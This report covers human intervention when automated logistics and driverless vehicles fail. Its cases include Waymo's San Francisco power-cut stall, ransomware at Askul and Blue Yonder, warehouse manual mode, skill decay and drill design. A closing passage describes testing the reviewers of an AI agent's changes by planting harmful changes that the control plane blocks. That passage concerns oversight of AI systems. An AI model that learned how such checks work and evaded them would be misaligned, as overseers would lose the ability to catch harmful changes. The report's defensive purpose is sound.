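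A stopped truck is dangerous to whoever comes up behind it. The formula for a warehouse robot's stopping distance applies here too. Suppose the driver of a loaded truck travels at 65 mph, or 29 meters per second, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and then slows by 4 meters per second every second:

29 × 1.5 + 29² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 149 meters.

If a driverless truck stops in its lane just past a bend, a driver who first sees it from 100 meters away could hit it at about 44 mph even while braking as hard as possible. US rules have long required drivers to set out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping on the roadside, but a truck with nobody aboard can't do that. It needs bright lights of its own and a roadside crew who can get there soon.

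In a depot, speeds are low and a stopped truck mostly gets in the way. If a driverless truck stops for 20 minutes in a gate that handles 30 trucks an hour, ten trucks line up behind it. At 25 meters each, they form a 250-meter queue that may reach a public road. Similarly, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks on July 4, 2026, and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. A depot can reduce this risk by marking the gate and main lanes as no-waiting zones, and by keeping someone on shift who is licensed to drive a tractor-trailer and has the means to switch a stopped truck to manual control.

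### How many people a hundred trucks need

Suppose each of 100 trucks asks for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes. The average number of people busy is

100 × 1 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3.

Four people could just handle the average workload, but they would often fall behind. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing formula predicts that two in three requests would have to wait, and that the average wait across all requests would be about two minutes. With six people, only about 15% would have to wait, and the average would drop to seven seconds, so six seems comfortable. Before its commercial launch, Aurora initially aimed to have one person monitor ten trucks, which would put ten people on duty for this fleet.

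The formula assumes that one truck's request has nothing to do with another's. If an ice storm closes a highway and all 100 ask at once, six people need

100 × 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33 minutes

to clear the queue. The average truck waits about a quarter of an hour, and the last ones wait for more than half an hour.

It gets worse if the trucks keep running into the same problem. Suppose each truck needs help again after every ten minutes of driving. Six people working constantly can answer three requests a minute, so each truck gets an answer once every 33 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes, gets help for two and waits for the other 21.

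Hiring for the worst case is expensive. Clearing 100 simultaneous requests in five minutes would take 40 people on duty. Aurora's specialists alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours, so keeping one person on duty day and night takes four employees. Keeping 40 on duty would therefore take 160 employees, more than the number of trucks, compared with 24 employees to keep six on duty.

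The operator's best option is usually to deal with the shared cause. One person can spend ten minutes confirming that the highway is closed and choosing a detour, then send the same answer to 90 trucks while the other five people help the remaining ten. Every truck gets an answer within ten minutes instead of 33. However, a mistake in the shared answer can affect all 90 trucks at once, so a second person should check it, and the first few trucks should try the detour before the rest follow.

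Dispatchers can also help by holding back trucks that haven't left. A company can train staff from other jobs as reserves, too. Aurora has cross-trained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists, though they are useful in a surge only if they can reach a workstation within minutes. These remedies all depend on someone noticing that the requests have a common cause, so a company should staff for the largest event that could affect many of its vehicles at once rather than for average demand.

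### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark light as a four-way stop. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the intersection for the reply.

The first traffic lights failed around noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities commission that its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park cars or return them to their depots.

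Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 in which someone had to retrieve it by hand. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings evidently went well.

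*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 PM and midnight during an emergency on a Saturday, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency.

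The city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo said at a hearing in March that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. This was a common-cause failure, since the hotline was the city's main way to get a car moved when remote assistance had failed. The hotline needs staff who remain available during a surge in requests from vehicles.

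The fleet was also large compared with the staff. Waymo (2026) said in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide. If all 829 cars had sent requests at once, and all 70 agents had worked only on San Francisco at two minutes per request, the last car would have waited about 24 minutes. The actual requests were more spread out, but the agents also had other cities to serve.

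Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it admitted afterward that it was still adjusting them to its current scale. Waymo also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. The problem was solved only after a text from the mayor.

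Requiring a person's approval caused some of the harm in this case. The cars could already handle most traffic lights that were out, and the remote assistant could often add little beyond a second look at the same intersection. Under the tests for giving decisions to people, a second look is a weak reason to make a car wait, particularly when the waiting car blocks an ambulance.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can react sooner than they did that evening. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they may do little in an earthquake that also damages roads and phone networks. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)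 that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle such an earthquake. The city asked for emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet. Members of its Board of Supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026), and the blocked parking area on July 4 suggests their doubts were reasonable.

The city can't properly judge the improvement because Waymo keeps the length and location of individual stops confidential. A two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one in the published total.

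### What carries over to freight

A power cut in one city would probably stop fewer highway trucks than Waymo taxis, because trucks on highways meet few traffic lights. But a closed highway, a dust storm, a failed mobile network or a bad software update could stop many trucks on the same route at once. Twenty trucks between Dallas and Houston may all reach the same closure within an hour, too many for a shoulder or truck stop with room for three.

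Stopped trucks are also harder to move than stopped cars. San Francisco's firefighters first try directing a stopped driverless car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If that fails, the company can release the car for them to drive away. Few police officers or firefighters have practice driving a loaded tractor-trailer. Waymo and the city already agree that they rely too much on first responders to move disabled cars. A freight operator would need its own drivers or a heavy tow truck within reach of the whole route.

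Basing remote staff far from the vehicles has risks, and so does basing them nearby. One San Francisco supervisor asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, which Markey's office considers a risk because they don't need a US driver's license. But a power cut in California doesn't affect the electricity supply in Manila. Aurora's Texas site is in a suburb of Dallas, close to the route it first served, so a bad storm there could stop trucks and keep staff from getting to work at the same time. The Pittsburgh site protects against that only if it has enough trained people to take over.

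An operator's control room can also become overloaded as a whole. In a job advertisement, Aurora describes a command center that handles fleet monitoring, dispatch coordination, incidents and remote assistance. In its guidance on running and expanding such centers, the nonprofit research organization MITRE (2025) lists remote assistance first among seven critical elements. Keeping these jobs together makes it easier to notice when several incidents share a cause and to hold back the next departures. But if everyone starts handling requests for help during a surge, nobody is left to do either. At least one person should leave those requests to others and have the authority to stop releasing trucks without asking a manager.

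Depots can also fail in the same event. Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 PM, two hours before the surge, because its own facilities had lost power. A freight depot without power may be unable to open its gates or find free bays, so recalling every truck could move the blockage to its entrance.

### Crash rates with less human driving

The delays in San Francisco are only part of Waymo's safety record, and the rest is a strong argument for less human driving. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that they also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse.

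An independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes for Waymo, with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

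Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars, and that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". The low crash rate comes from cars that could get help from a person, so it doesn't show that they would be as safe without that help. The rate also leaves out delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

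Even so, the figures support Aurora's rule that remote staff may advise but not drive. If the software crashes less often than a person at the wheel, a remote driver watching delayed video is unlikely to do better at highway speed. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph, where a delay does less harm, and this may be a sensible exception to Aurora's rule for a truck stuck in a depot gate.

There is much less evidence about trucks. At the crash rate in the insurance study, human drivers would have had about 1.8 crashes in Aurora's 440,000 miles, so even a crash-free record over that distance could easily be luck. Freeway trucking also has different risks from city taxi rides.

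### Waymo's freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

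Remote assistance of the kind Aurora describes begins with a request from the vehicle. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one detects no problem to report, so adding staff to answer requests wouldn't help. Someone outside the vehicle would have to notice the mistake, for instance by comparing each vehicle's position with a list of current road closures. Construction zones are also common on the highways that driverless trucks use.

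Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Waymo had already paused them nationwide in May after similar incidents, then gradually resumed them from late July. The changes it made in between evidently didn't solve the problem.

Waymo could keep its taxis working on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. A driverless truck whose whole route is freeway has no such alternative. A company that sends 20 driverless loads to Houston every evening might suddenly need 20 drivers, possibly for two months or more, at the same time as every other customer of that operator. The company will find drivers more easily if it has kept using them for some of those loads.

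## Working by hand when the central system is down

Manual mode is a rehearsed way to keep working, usually more slowly, without the central coordinator. A warehouse needs this because it has only the people already in the building when the coordinator fails, while a company that loses its driverless trucks can look for drivers to replace them.

### What people need before they can start

To send out the kettle from the earlier example by hand, a picker needs to know that someone ordered it, where it is and which truck it should leave on. All of this normally comes from the central software, so the site needs a recent copy somewhere else. A computer in the building can save the open orders and stock locations every hour, and a printer connected by cable can print them as lists sorted by aisle. The computer should connect to the main network only while it copies, because otherwise whatever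 destroys the stock record could also destroy the copy. It also holds customers' names and addresses, so it belongs in a locked room.

An hour-old list of bin contents is good enough for picking by hand. If pickers have taken 20,000 items from a site's 400,000 bins since the list was copied, they have changed at most 5% of the bins, and many of those still hold something. A picker who finds an empty bin can mark the line and move on. A week-old list would repeatedly send pickers to empty bins.

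Staff also need instructions on paper or on a device that works without the network, because they can't open a procedure stored behind a login when logins fail. Parcel carriers often issue labels through their own software, so the site may need blank waybills or a block of tracking numbers agreed in advance. Pickers have to write down what they take so that someone can correct the stock record later. The robots in an area have to be locked out before anyone walks into it.

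Somebody on every shift needs the authority to start manual mode without asking headquarters. People tend to wait because each update makes it seem that the system will be back soon. One Amazon worker described ten hours on standby during the AWS outage. A written rule makes the decision easier, for example that the shift lead starts manual mode once the outage is expected to last longer than a set time.

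### Shelves nobody can reach

These preparations don't help if people can't reach the stock, as in a grid of stacked containers like Ocado's. In a stack of 16, an average container has seven or eight others above it. If each weighs 25 kilograms, a worker would have to lift out about 190 kilograms by hand to reach one item, while standing on rails meant for robots.

Movable pods are somewhat better. Robots drive underneath them, so a site can pack them tightly into blocks where only the outer pods face an aisle. In a block six pods wide and ten long, 28 of the 60 pods do.

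A site can keep its fastest-selling goods on ordinary shelves as a reserve for manual work. But many orders contain several products, and the shelves have to hold all of them. If they cover 80% of the products people order, an order for one product can leave by hand four times out of five. For an order with three, the chance is only

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%,

assuming that the products are unrelated. The shift lead should therefore print the single-product orders first.

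### Askul's two months without its logistics system

Askul, which sells office and household supplies in Japan, runs ten distribution centers, all of them automated. On October 19, 2025, ransomware stopped them. The next day, Askul's first notice to the stock exchange (2025) reported that the company had stopped taking and shipping orders on all its shopping services.

The attackers had broken in on June 5 through a contractor's administrator account that was exempt from the second login step. They encrypted several of the systems that run the distribution centers, along with backup files in the same data center, according to Askul's investigation, which the security company Trend Micro (2025) quotes. Askul (2026) adds in its sustainability report that investigators found no trace of intrusion in the web shops or the core business systems. So Askul still had a working shop and a building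 full of goods, but no system linking the two.

*BCP Measures by Distributing the Functions of Distribution Centers* (2023), from Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies, describes how Askul spread its work over several centers to prepare for storms and heavy rain. This helps against a typhoon, which is unlikely to reach ten centers at once, but an attack on the software they all rely on can stop every center (a common-cause failure).

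On October 29, ten days after the attack, Askul began trial shipments by hand, bypassing its logistics system. It started with 37 items, including copy paper and toilet paper, and planned to expand to 237 in mid-November, according to Jiji Press' *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025). Customers had to order by fax. Starting with copy paper was probably wise, because it sells in large quantities and a worker can find it without a database.

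Askul's corporate customers could order on the web again from December 3, according to Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes Online Orders after Cyberattack* (2025). Two weeks later, system-based shipping restarted at two centers in and near Tokyo. Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025) reports that the other eight centers were to follow gradually and that Askul's president would not predict when everything would be back.

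Askul's half-year report (2026) says that manual shipments did not make up for the usual sales, but does not give a share. Judging roughly from the accounts, manual work probably replaced at most a tenth of normal sales in the month after the attack. Askul's two web businesses sold ¥29.7 billion less in the half-year to November 20 than a year earlier, and only the last month of that period came after the attack. They normally sell a little over ¥30 billion a month, for example ¥31.6 billion in August 2025, according to FilingReader's *Askul reports strong August performance for fiscal year 2026* (2025). The company therefore lost nearly a whole month's sales.

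Sales recovered to ¥8.9 billion in the next accounting month, 25% of the year-earlier figure. Japan IR's *Notice of Monthly Sales Performance for December* (2026) wrongly presents the 25.0% as an increase, which the August figure rules out. Web orders resumed partway through that accounting month, so 25% overstates what people managed by hand.

For the half-year, Askul recorded a special loss of ¥5.2 billion for repairing systems, keeping idle warehouses ready and writing off expired goods. Over the full year, its sales fell from ¥481 billion to ¥400 billion, and it made a net loss of ¥22 billion after a ¥9 billion profit the year before, according to its annual report (2026). Six months after the attack, the main business still had about 6% fewer buyers than a year earlier, according to Askul's sales notice for April 2026.

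Other retailers had trouble shipping too. Trend Micro points out that the department store chain Sogo & Seibu and the company behind Muji both used Askul's logistics service. Such retailers can't switch to manual work by themselves, because their goods are in another company's building.

### Blue Yonder's customers

On November 21, 2024, ransomware disrupted software that Blue Yonder, a Panasonic subsidiary, runs on its own servers for shops and warehouses. Some customers depended on the software much more than others.

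After a vendor was hacked, Starbucks lost the system that schedules its staff and tracks their hours, and managers had to tally hours and pay by hand, according to Heinzl (2024), in *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* reports that around 11,000 stores were affected. Starbucks could process payroll again within five days of the attack and said customers noticed no difference, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*. Baristas can make coffee without scheduling software, and each manager had to record only one store's hours. It would have been much harder for a single office to do this for every store.

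Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, lost its warehouse management systems for fresh food and produce, while those for frozen and shelf-stable food kept working. It switched to a backup system, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). When a spokesperson told Supply Chain Dive that the backup was working well, some products were still not fully available in some stores. A backup can handle most of the volume and still leave gaps. Delays are especially harmful for fresh food because it can spoil before a backlog clears.

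DHL also used Blue Yonder's technology but said the attack had not directly affected it. The attack hit Blue Yonder's hosted service, so a customer that ran the software on its own servers would presumably have been safe. A site that lists Blue Yonder among its dependencies should also note who runs the software and where.

These accounts are based on short statements that the companies made during the incident. The statements include no figures, so they show which jobs people could take over but not how much slower or more expensive the work became.

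### Paper logs for truck drivers

US law limits truck drivers' working hours, and most drivers record theirs with an electronic logging device in the cab. Ransomware hit Orbcomm, which supplies these devices and tracking software, on September 6, 2023 (CDLLife, 2023). One customer told Transport Topics that its whole fleet had lost both electronic logs and GPS tracking (*ELD Company Orbcomm Hit With Ransomware Attack*, 2023).

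Drivers could keep working because the rules already provided for a broken device. Drivers may then use paper logs for up to eight days, according to Overdrive's *Omnitracs*, an article about an outage at another supplier. Eight days would have run out in mid-September, but Orbcomm was aiming to restore service by September 28. On September 12, the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, signed a waiver letter, *Extension for the Use of Paper Records of Duty Status* (2023). It let drivers of trucks with the two affected device models keep using paper, or other logging software, until service returned or September 29, whichever came first. Each affected truck had to carry a copy of the waiver letter to show inspectors.

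This case was the most orderly of the three because drivers knew their own hours, the paper form already existed, inspectors could read it, and a named official could extend the deadline. A company planning for manual mode should ask early whether it needs a regulator's permission, since getting permission may take longer than getting the paper forms.

The paper replaced only the log, though. A dispatcher who can't see the trucks on a map has to phone the drivers. With 200 trucks and three minutes per call, that takes

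200 × 3 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

of work for one round of positions. Four dispatchers would finish in two and a half hours, and by then the first trucks they called could be 150 miles further on. A truck with nobody aboard has no driver to phone.

### What these cases have in common with a failed coordinator

In all of these cases, conventional software stopped because criminals attacked it, and no AI failed. But a picker whose screen goes blank needs the same list, reachable shelf and permission whatever the cause. The attacks are therefore good evidence of what people can do without central software, though they are no evidence of how often AI coordinators will fail.

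Ransomware attacks are probably worse than most AI failures would be. An attack can destroy the stock record, and engineers have to check every server before they can trust it again. A site that switches off a faulty AI model usually still has its data, and perhaps an older program that can assign the work.

A site whose coordinator is working poorly, unlike one hit by ransomware, may still ship far more than people can by hand. If it normally ships 10,000 orders an hour and people can manage 1,500, manual work is faster only if output falls by more than 85%. Staff should usually limit or correct the coordinator and save manual mode for when it is down, unless the robots are endangering people or sending out the wrong goods.

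### The backlog

A site that receives 10,000 orders an hour and can ship only 1,500 by hand falls behind quickly. In a 12-hour outage, the backlog grows to

(10,000 − 1,500) × 12 = 102,000 orders.

New orders keep arriving at 10,000 an hour after the system returns, so the site can reduce the backlog only with its spare capacity. With 10% to spare, it can ship 11,000 orders an hour, which reduces the backlog by 1,000 an hour. Recovering from a half-day outage takes another 102 hours, or over four days of working around the clock.

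| Spare capacity | Hours to catch up, with no manual work | Hours to catch up, with 1,500 orders an hour by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 204 |
| 10% | 120 | 102 |
| 20% | 60 | 51 |
| 50% | 24 | 20 |

Manual work cuts the catch-up time by only 15%, while doubling the spare capacity halves it. Sending orders to other warehouses also frees capacity. If they take 2,000 of the new orders each hour, the backlog shrinks by 3,000 orders an hour and the site catches up in 34 hours.

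Managers also have to choose which orders go first. If the site ships the oldest first, a customer who orders just as the system comes back waits about nine hours, and the wait for later orders shrinks to nothing over the next four days. If new orders go first, they all leave on time, but the last of the old ones leaves 102 hours after the restart. Nine hours is often short enough to meet a next-day delivery promise, so shipping the oldest orders first is usually better, except for urgent goods and orders due on trucks about to leave.

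This calculation holds only for outages short enough that customers will wait. In two months, the same site would fall about 12 million orders behind. Customers won't wait that long for copy paper, so a company in Askul's position has to stop taking most orders and accept the loss.

### When a planned shutdown is better

The backlog figures assume that people start picking the moment the system fails and that the robots restart the moment it returns. In practice, it might take an hour to print the lists and get everyone in place. Afterward, someone has to enter everything people took by hand, or robots will fetch pods for goods that are gone. If that delays the restart by an hour, the site loses 11,000 orders' worth of robot work. The net gain from manual mode is then

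1,500 × (hours of outage − 1) − 11,000 orders,

which is positive only if the outage lasts more than about eight hours and twenty minutes. In a 12-hour outage the gain is 5,500 orders, far less than the 18,000 the simple calculation implies. For a three-hour outage, a planned shutdown is clearly better.

A site can avoid most of that delay by picking only from shelves the robots don't use. The robots can then restart at once, while clerks enter the manual picks separately. This would make manual mode worthwhile soon after the first hour.

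In a planned shutdown, staff stop offering same-day delivery in the web shop, hold incoming trucks before the docks fill up, let loaded trucks leave and keep the cold rooms running. The restart is easier because they do this while the building is still in order. During the shutdown, staff can do repairs and cleaning or go home with pay.

Sometimes a shutdown is better even in a long outage:

- The stock is in dense storage, and reaching it would mean climbing onto the machinery.
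- Attackers may have altered the stock record, and nobody has checked it yet.
- A wrong item could hurt someone, as with medicine, and the scanner that normally catches mistakes is down.
- Nobody can confirm that the robots will stay still.

A hospital's urgent order may justify sending two trained people into a safely locked area to fill the order by hand, even if the outage will last only an hour.

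In data centers, technicians can often run chillers and pumps from panels on the machines, if they get there in time. In the earlier example, a hall with little chilled water warmed by a degree every 16 seconds. No one can walk between ten pumps that quickly, so technicians should shut down the less important servers first, because the hall warms half as fast with half the servers off. If only the control plane fails, it is usually best to leave the running servers alone and forbid changes until the control plane is back.

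### Skills that fade

Manual mode also depends on people who can still do the work. In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to undermine the skills it relies on. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and a takeover usually calls for more skill than ordinary work because something unusual has gone wrong. Operators get the least practice in a plant that rarely fails, so that plant may need to spend the most on training them. Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have that experience.

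For a long time, much of the evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation came from pilots, but researchers have since measured the effect in doctors who use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done thousands of colonoscopies, at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. That is a large drop for such experienced doctors, but AI may not account for all of it, because the study did not assign doctors to the two periods at random and the patients or the workload may have changed.

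People may also never learn a skill if they have AI help from the start. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill an engineer needs to repair a server without the usual AI agent. The quiz came right after a short task, so it doesn't measure how people would do after a year on the job.

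Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (July 2026) warns data center operators that skill decay is an operational risk they often overlook. It also notes that AI could help sites fill vacancies by simplifying some jobs. That benefit makes the problem harder to avoid, because a site that hires less experienced people and relies on software to guide them has, in effect, fewer people who can manage without it.

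Nobody seems to have measured how quickly warehouse or data center staff lose these skills. The rate probably depends on the task. Almost anyone can follow a printed list to a numbered shelf after ten minutes of instruction. Deciding which trailers to load first without a screen, or balancing a chilled water system by hand, takes judgment that people lose more easily. Shift leads and technicians therefore need practice more than pickers do.

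### From pickers to engineers

Automation also changes who is in the building. At Walmart's automated warehouses, pay for mechanical and electrical engineers now exceeds pay for unskilled warehouse workers, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities* (Tangermann, 2026). Walmart's executives expect fewer warehouse workers overall and expect many to move into jobs managing and repairing robots. For now, those warehouses need both engineers and warehouse workers, because the robots break down often and can't handle heavy goods such as bags of dog food.

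The payroll comparison means that a site can spend more on labor than before and still have too few people for manual work. It doesn't mean that engineers outnumber pickers, since fifty engineers at $100,000 a year cost slightly more than 110 pickers at $45,000. If one person can pick and pack 15 orders an hour from a paper list, shipping 1,500 an hour takes 100 people on the floor at once. Those 110 pickers would be spread over several shifts, with perhaps 30 in the building at any time, enough for 450 orders an hour.

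Engineers could pick too, but during an outage they are needed for the repair. A company can make up some of the shortage with office staff, people from a nearby site or temporary workers from an agency under contract. All of them need training beforehand, and the agency may also be sending workers to other companies affected by the same supplier's failure. If the manual mode was designed when the site employed 400 pickers, the company needs to re-estimate how much work the site can do by hand whenever staffing changes.

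### What drills cost

A drill can be fairly small. One version is to run a tenth of the floor by hand for four hours on a quiet day. At the earlier figure of $20,000 for a stopped hour, that part of the floor is worth $2,000 an hour. Manual work keeps 15% of its output, so the drill costs

0.85 × $2,000 × 4 = $6,800

in lost output. Another 20 people at $30 an hour add $2,400, for a total of $9,200. The true cost is lower if the site has enough spare capacity to catch up the same week.

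The benefit comes mostly from rare long outages. Askul took ten days to begin shipping by hand. A practiced site might start after one day and gain nine days of manual work. At 15% of $20,000, each hour of that work is worth $3,000:

9 × 24 × $3,000 = $648,000.

If such an outage happens once in 20 years, the drills are worth about $32,000 a year. Two drills a year cost $18,400 and pay for themselves, but four cost $36,800, slightly more than they are worth. If it happens once in 50 years, only one drill a year is worth the money.

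These figures are rough. Askul may have spent much of those ten days on security checks that no drill would have shortened. But the calculation leaves out customers who never return and shorter outages, in which a practiced crew also starts sooner. A site with mostly dense storage benefits much less from hand-picking drills and should practice an orderly shutdown and restart instead.

Staff turnover is a reason to hold short drills often. If 8% of workers leave each month, about 61% of those who took part in a drill are still there after six months, and 37% after a year. Two half-day drills a year therefore leave more trained people in the building, on average, than one full-day drill.

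A site manager judged on weekly output has good reason to postpone a drill whenever the site is busy, and most sites are always busy. Someone above the manager should set the date and lower the site's output targets to allow for the drill.

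## Testing and proving that people can intervene

A drill keeps people in practice, and a timed drill also provides evidence of whether they can intervene, which a written procedure does not. Any auditor could have confirmed that Waymo had a hotline for first responders, but callers waited on hold during the San Francisco power cut.

### What to measure

Five measures cover most of what an auditor needs, but each is easy to record in a way that makes a site look better than it is.

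| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The fault begins | A person reports the right problem | Stopping the clock when an alarm appears on a screen |
| Time to reach authority | That report | Someone with permission to act decides to act | Testing only when that person is at their desk |
| Time to take effect | Someone gives the command | The machines have actually changed what they do | Trusting the software's own "stopped" message |
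| Share that work | Not timed | Not timed | Leaving out faults that nobody noticed |
| Time to restore | Service stops | Output is back to an agreed level, such as 90% of normal | Stopping the clock when the server restarts |

The last mistake can be large, as in the October 2025 AWS outage, when the server rental service recovered many hours after the database did.

An intervention is in time if

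time to notice + time to reach authority + time to take effect < time until harm.

An average response time can hide a failure. Suppose a faulty AI coordinator jams the warehouse floor after ten minutes. In nine drills people stop it after four minutes, but in a tenth they take 40 because the shift lead's phone is off. The average is 7.6 minutes, so the site seems to pass even though people intervened far too late in one drill. The auditor should count how many drills beat the ten-minute limit and look closely at the slowest.

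Some test cases should present sound recommendations, because a manager who rejects everything would score perfectly on a test made up only of bad ones. If half the recommendations are sound, the auditor can also count how often people override them and measure what those overrides cost.

### Running drills without causing harm

Every drill needs a controller from outside the shift who can end it at once, and an agreed phrase that means "this is real". The robots' safety layer stays on throughout. In an unannounced drill, the people on shift don't know when it will happen, but the site manager and the safety officer do, and so does the fire service if an alarm could reach it. Staff should know that such drills happen and that slow results won't count against them personally, because otherwise they will learn to hide slow results.

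| Site | What the controller takes away or plants | What prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | The coordinator's link to one zone | An empty zone, working scanners and a link the controller can restore in seconds |
| Depot | An open highway, by sending the dispatcher a false closure notice | If the dispatcher misses it, the trucks leave on a road that is in fact open |
| Data center | One chiller | Spare cooling that technicians tested that morning, and a temperature at which the drill ends |

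In the warehouse, the team first rehearses on a simulator. Then it picks a zone of 100 robots, checks that nobody is inside and that no robot will stop in a fire exit, and blocks the coordinator's messages to those robots, so they stop. Observers time how long the shift lead takes to notice and close the zone, check that other robots stay out, and time the restart. Stopping a tenth of the floor for half an hour costs about $1,000, at the earlier figure of $20,000 an hour. Once the site has done this several times without trouble, it can cut off the whole floor and go into manual mode once a year, after the last evening truck has left.

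Losing the coordinator is easy to notice. To test a less obvious fault, the controller can plant a plausible but wrong staffing recommendation, such as moving four people away from a growing backlog. If the manager accepts it, the controller cancels the move before anyone walks across the building.

A depot can test how it handles a surge in requests for help without stopping any trucks. The operator replays 100 recorded requests to the six people on duty while a separate team looks after the real fleet. To test a lost connection, the depot disconnects one truck in a closed yard, with a licensed driver in the cab, and times how long someone takes to get it out of the lane. At the busiest point of the surge, someone should also phone the operator's hotline from outside, as a police officer would.

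The data center drill needs a calculation beforehand, because the hall goes on warming after the controller ends the drill. The latest safe moment to end it is when the hall reaches

temperature limit − (time to restore cooling ÷ time to warm by 1°C).

In the earlier example, a hall with plenty of chilled water warmed by a degree about every 100 seconds. If restoring the chiller takes three minutes and the limit is 30°C, the controller has to end the drill by 28.2°C, and 26°C would be more sensible. The hall with only air and steel would warm by 11°C in those three minutes, so the drill would be too dangerous there. Technicians can practice on a simulator instead, or the site can keep a second chiller running during the drill and test only how soon they notice that the first has tripped.

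The same team can block all calls to the AI supplier for an hour, disable the normal login for a few engineers to see whether their emergency accounts work, and restore last night's backup on a spare system.

Reviewers of an AI agent's changes need a different test, because they may get bored and miss a harmful change. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners catch them. A company can similarly add a harmful change to the review queue, marked so that the control plane will refuse it even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted changes, their catch rate is 75%, and the true rate is probably between about 63% and 84%. The measured rate would replace the 60% that this kind of calculation otherwise has to assume. Planting too many changes would inflate the result, since reviewers who find a bad change every day stay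 more alert than they would in a normal month.

### What sixty successful drills show

Suppose people at a site have stepped in successfully in all 60 of its drills. The true failure rate could still be several percent. If people failed 5% of the time, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

or slightly less than one in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out failure rates above about 5% but says little about anything lower. A quick approximation for a record without failures is 3 divided by the number of drills.

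| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

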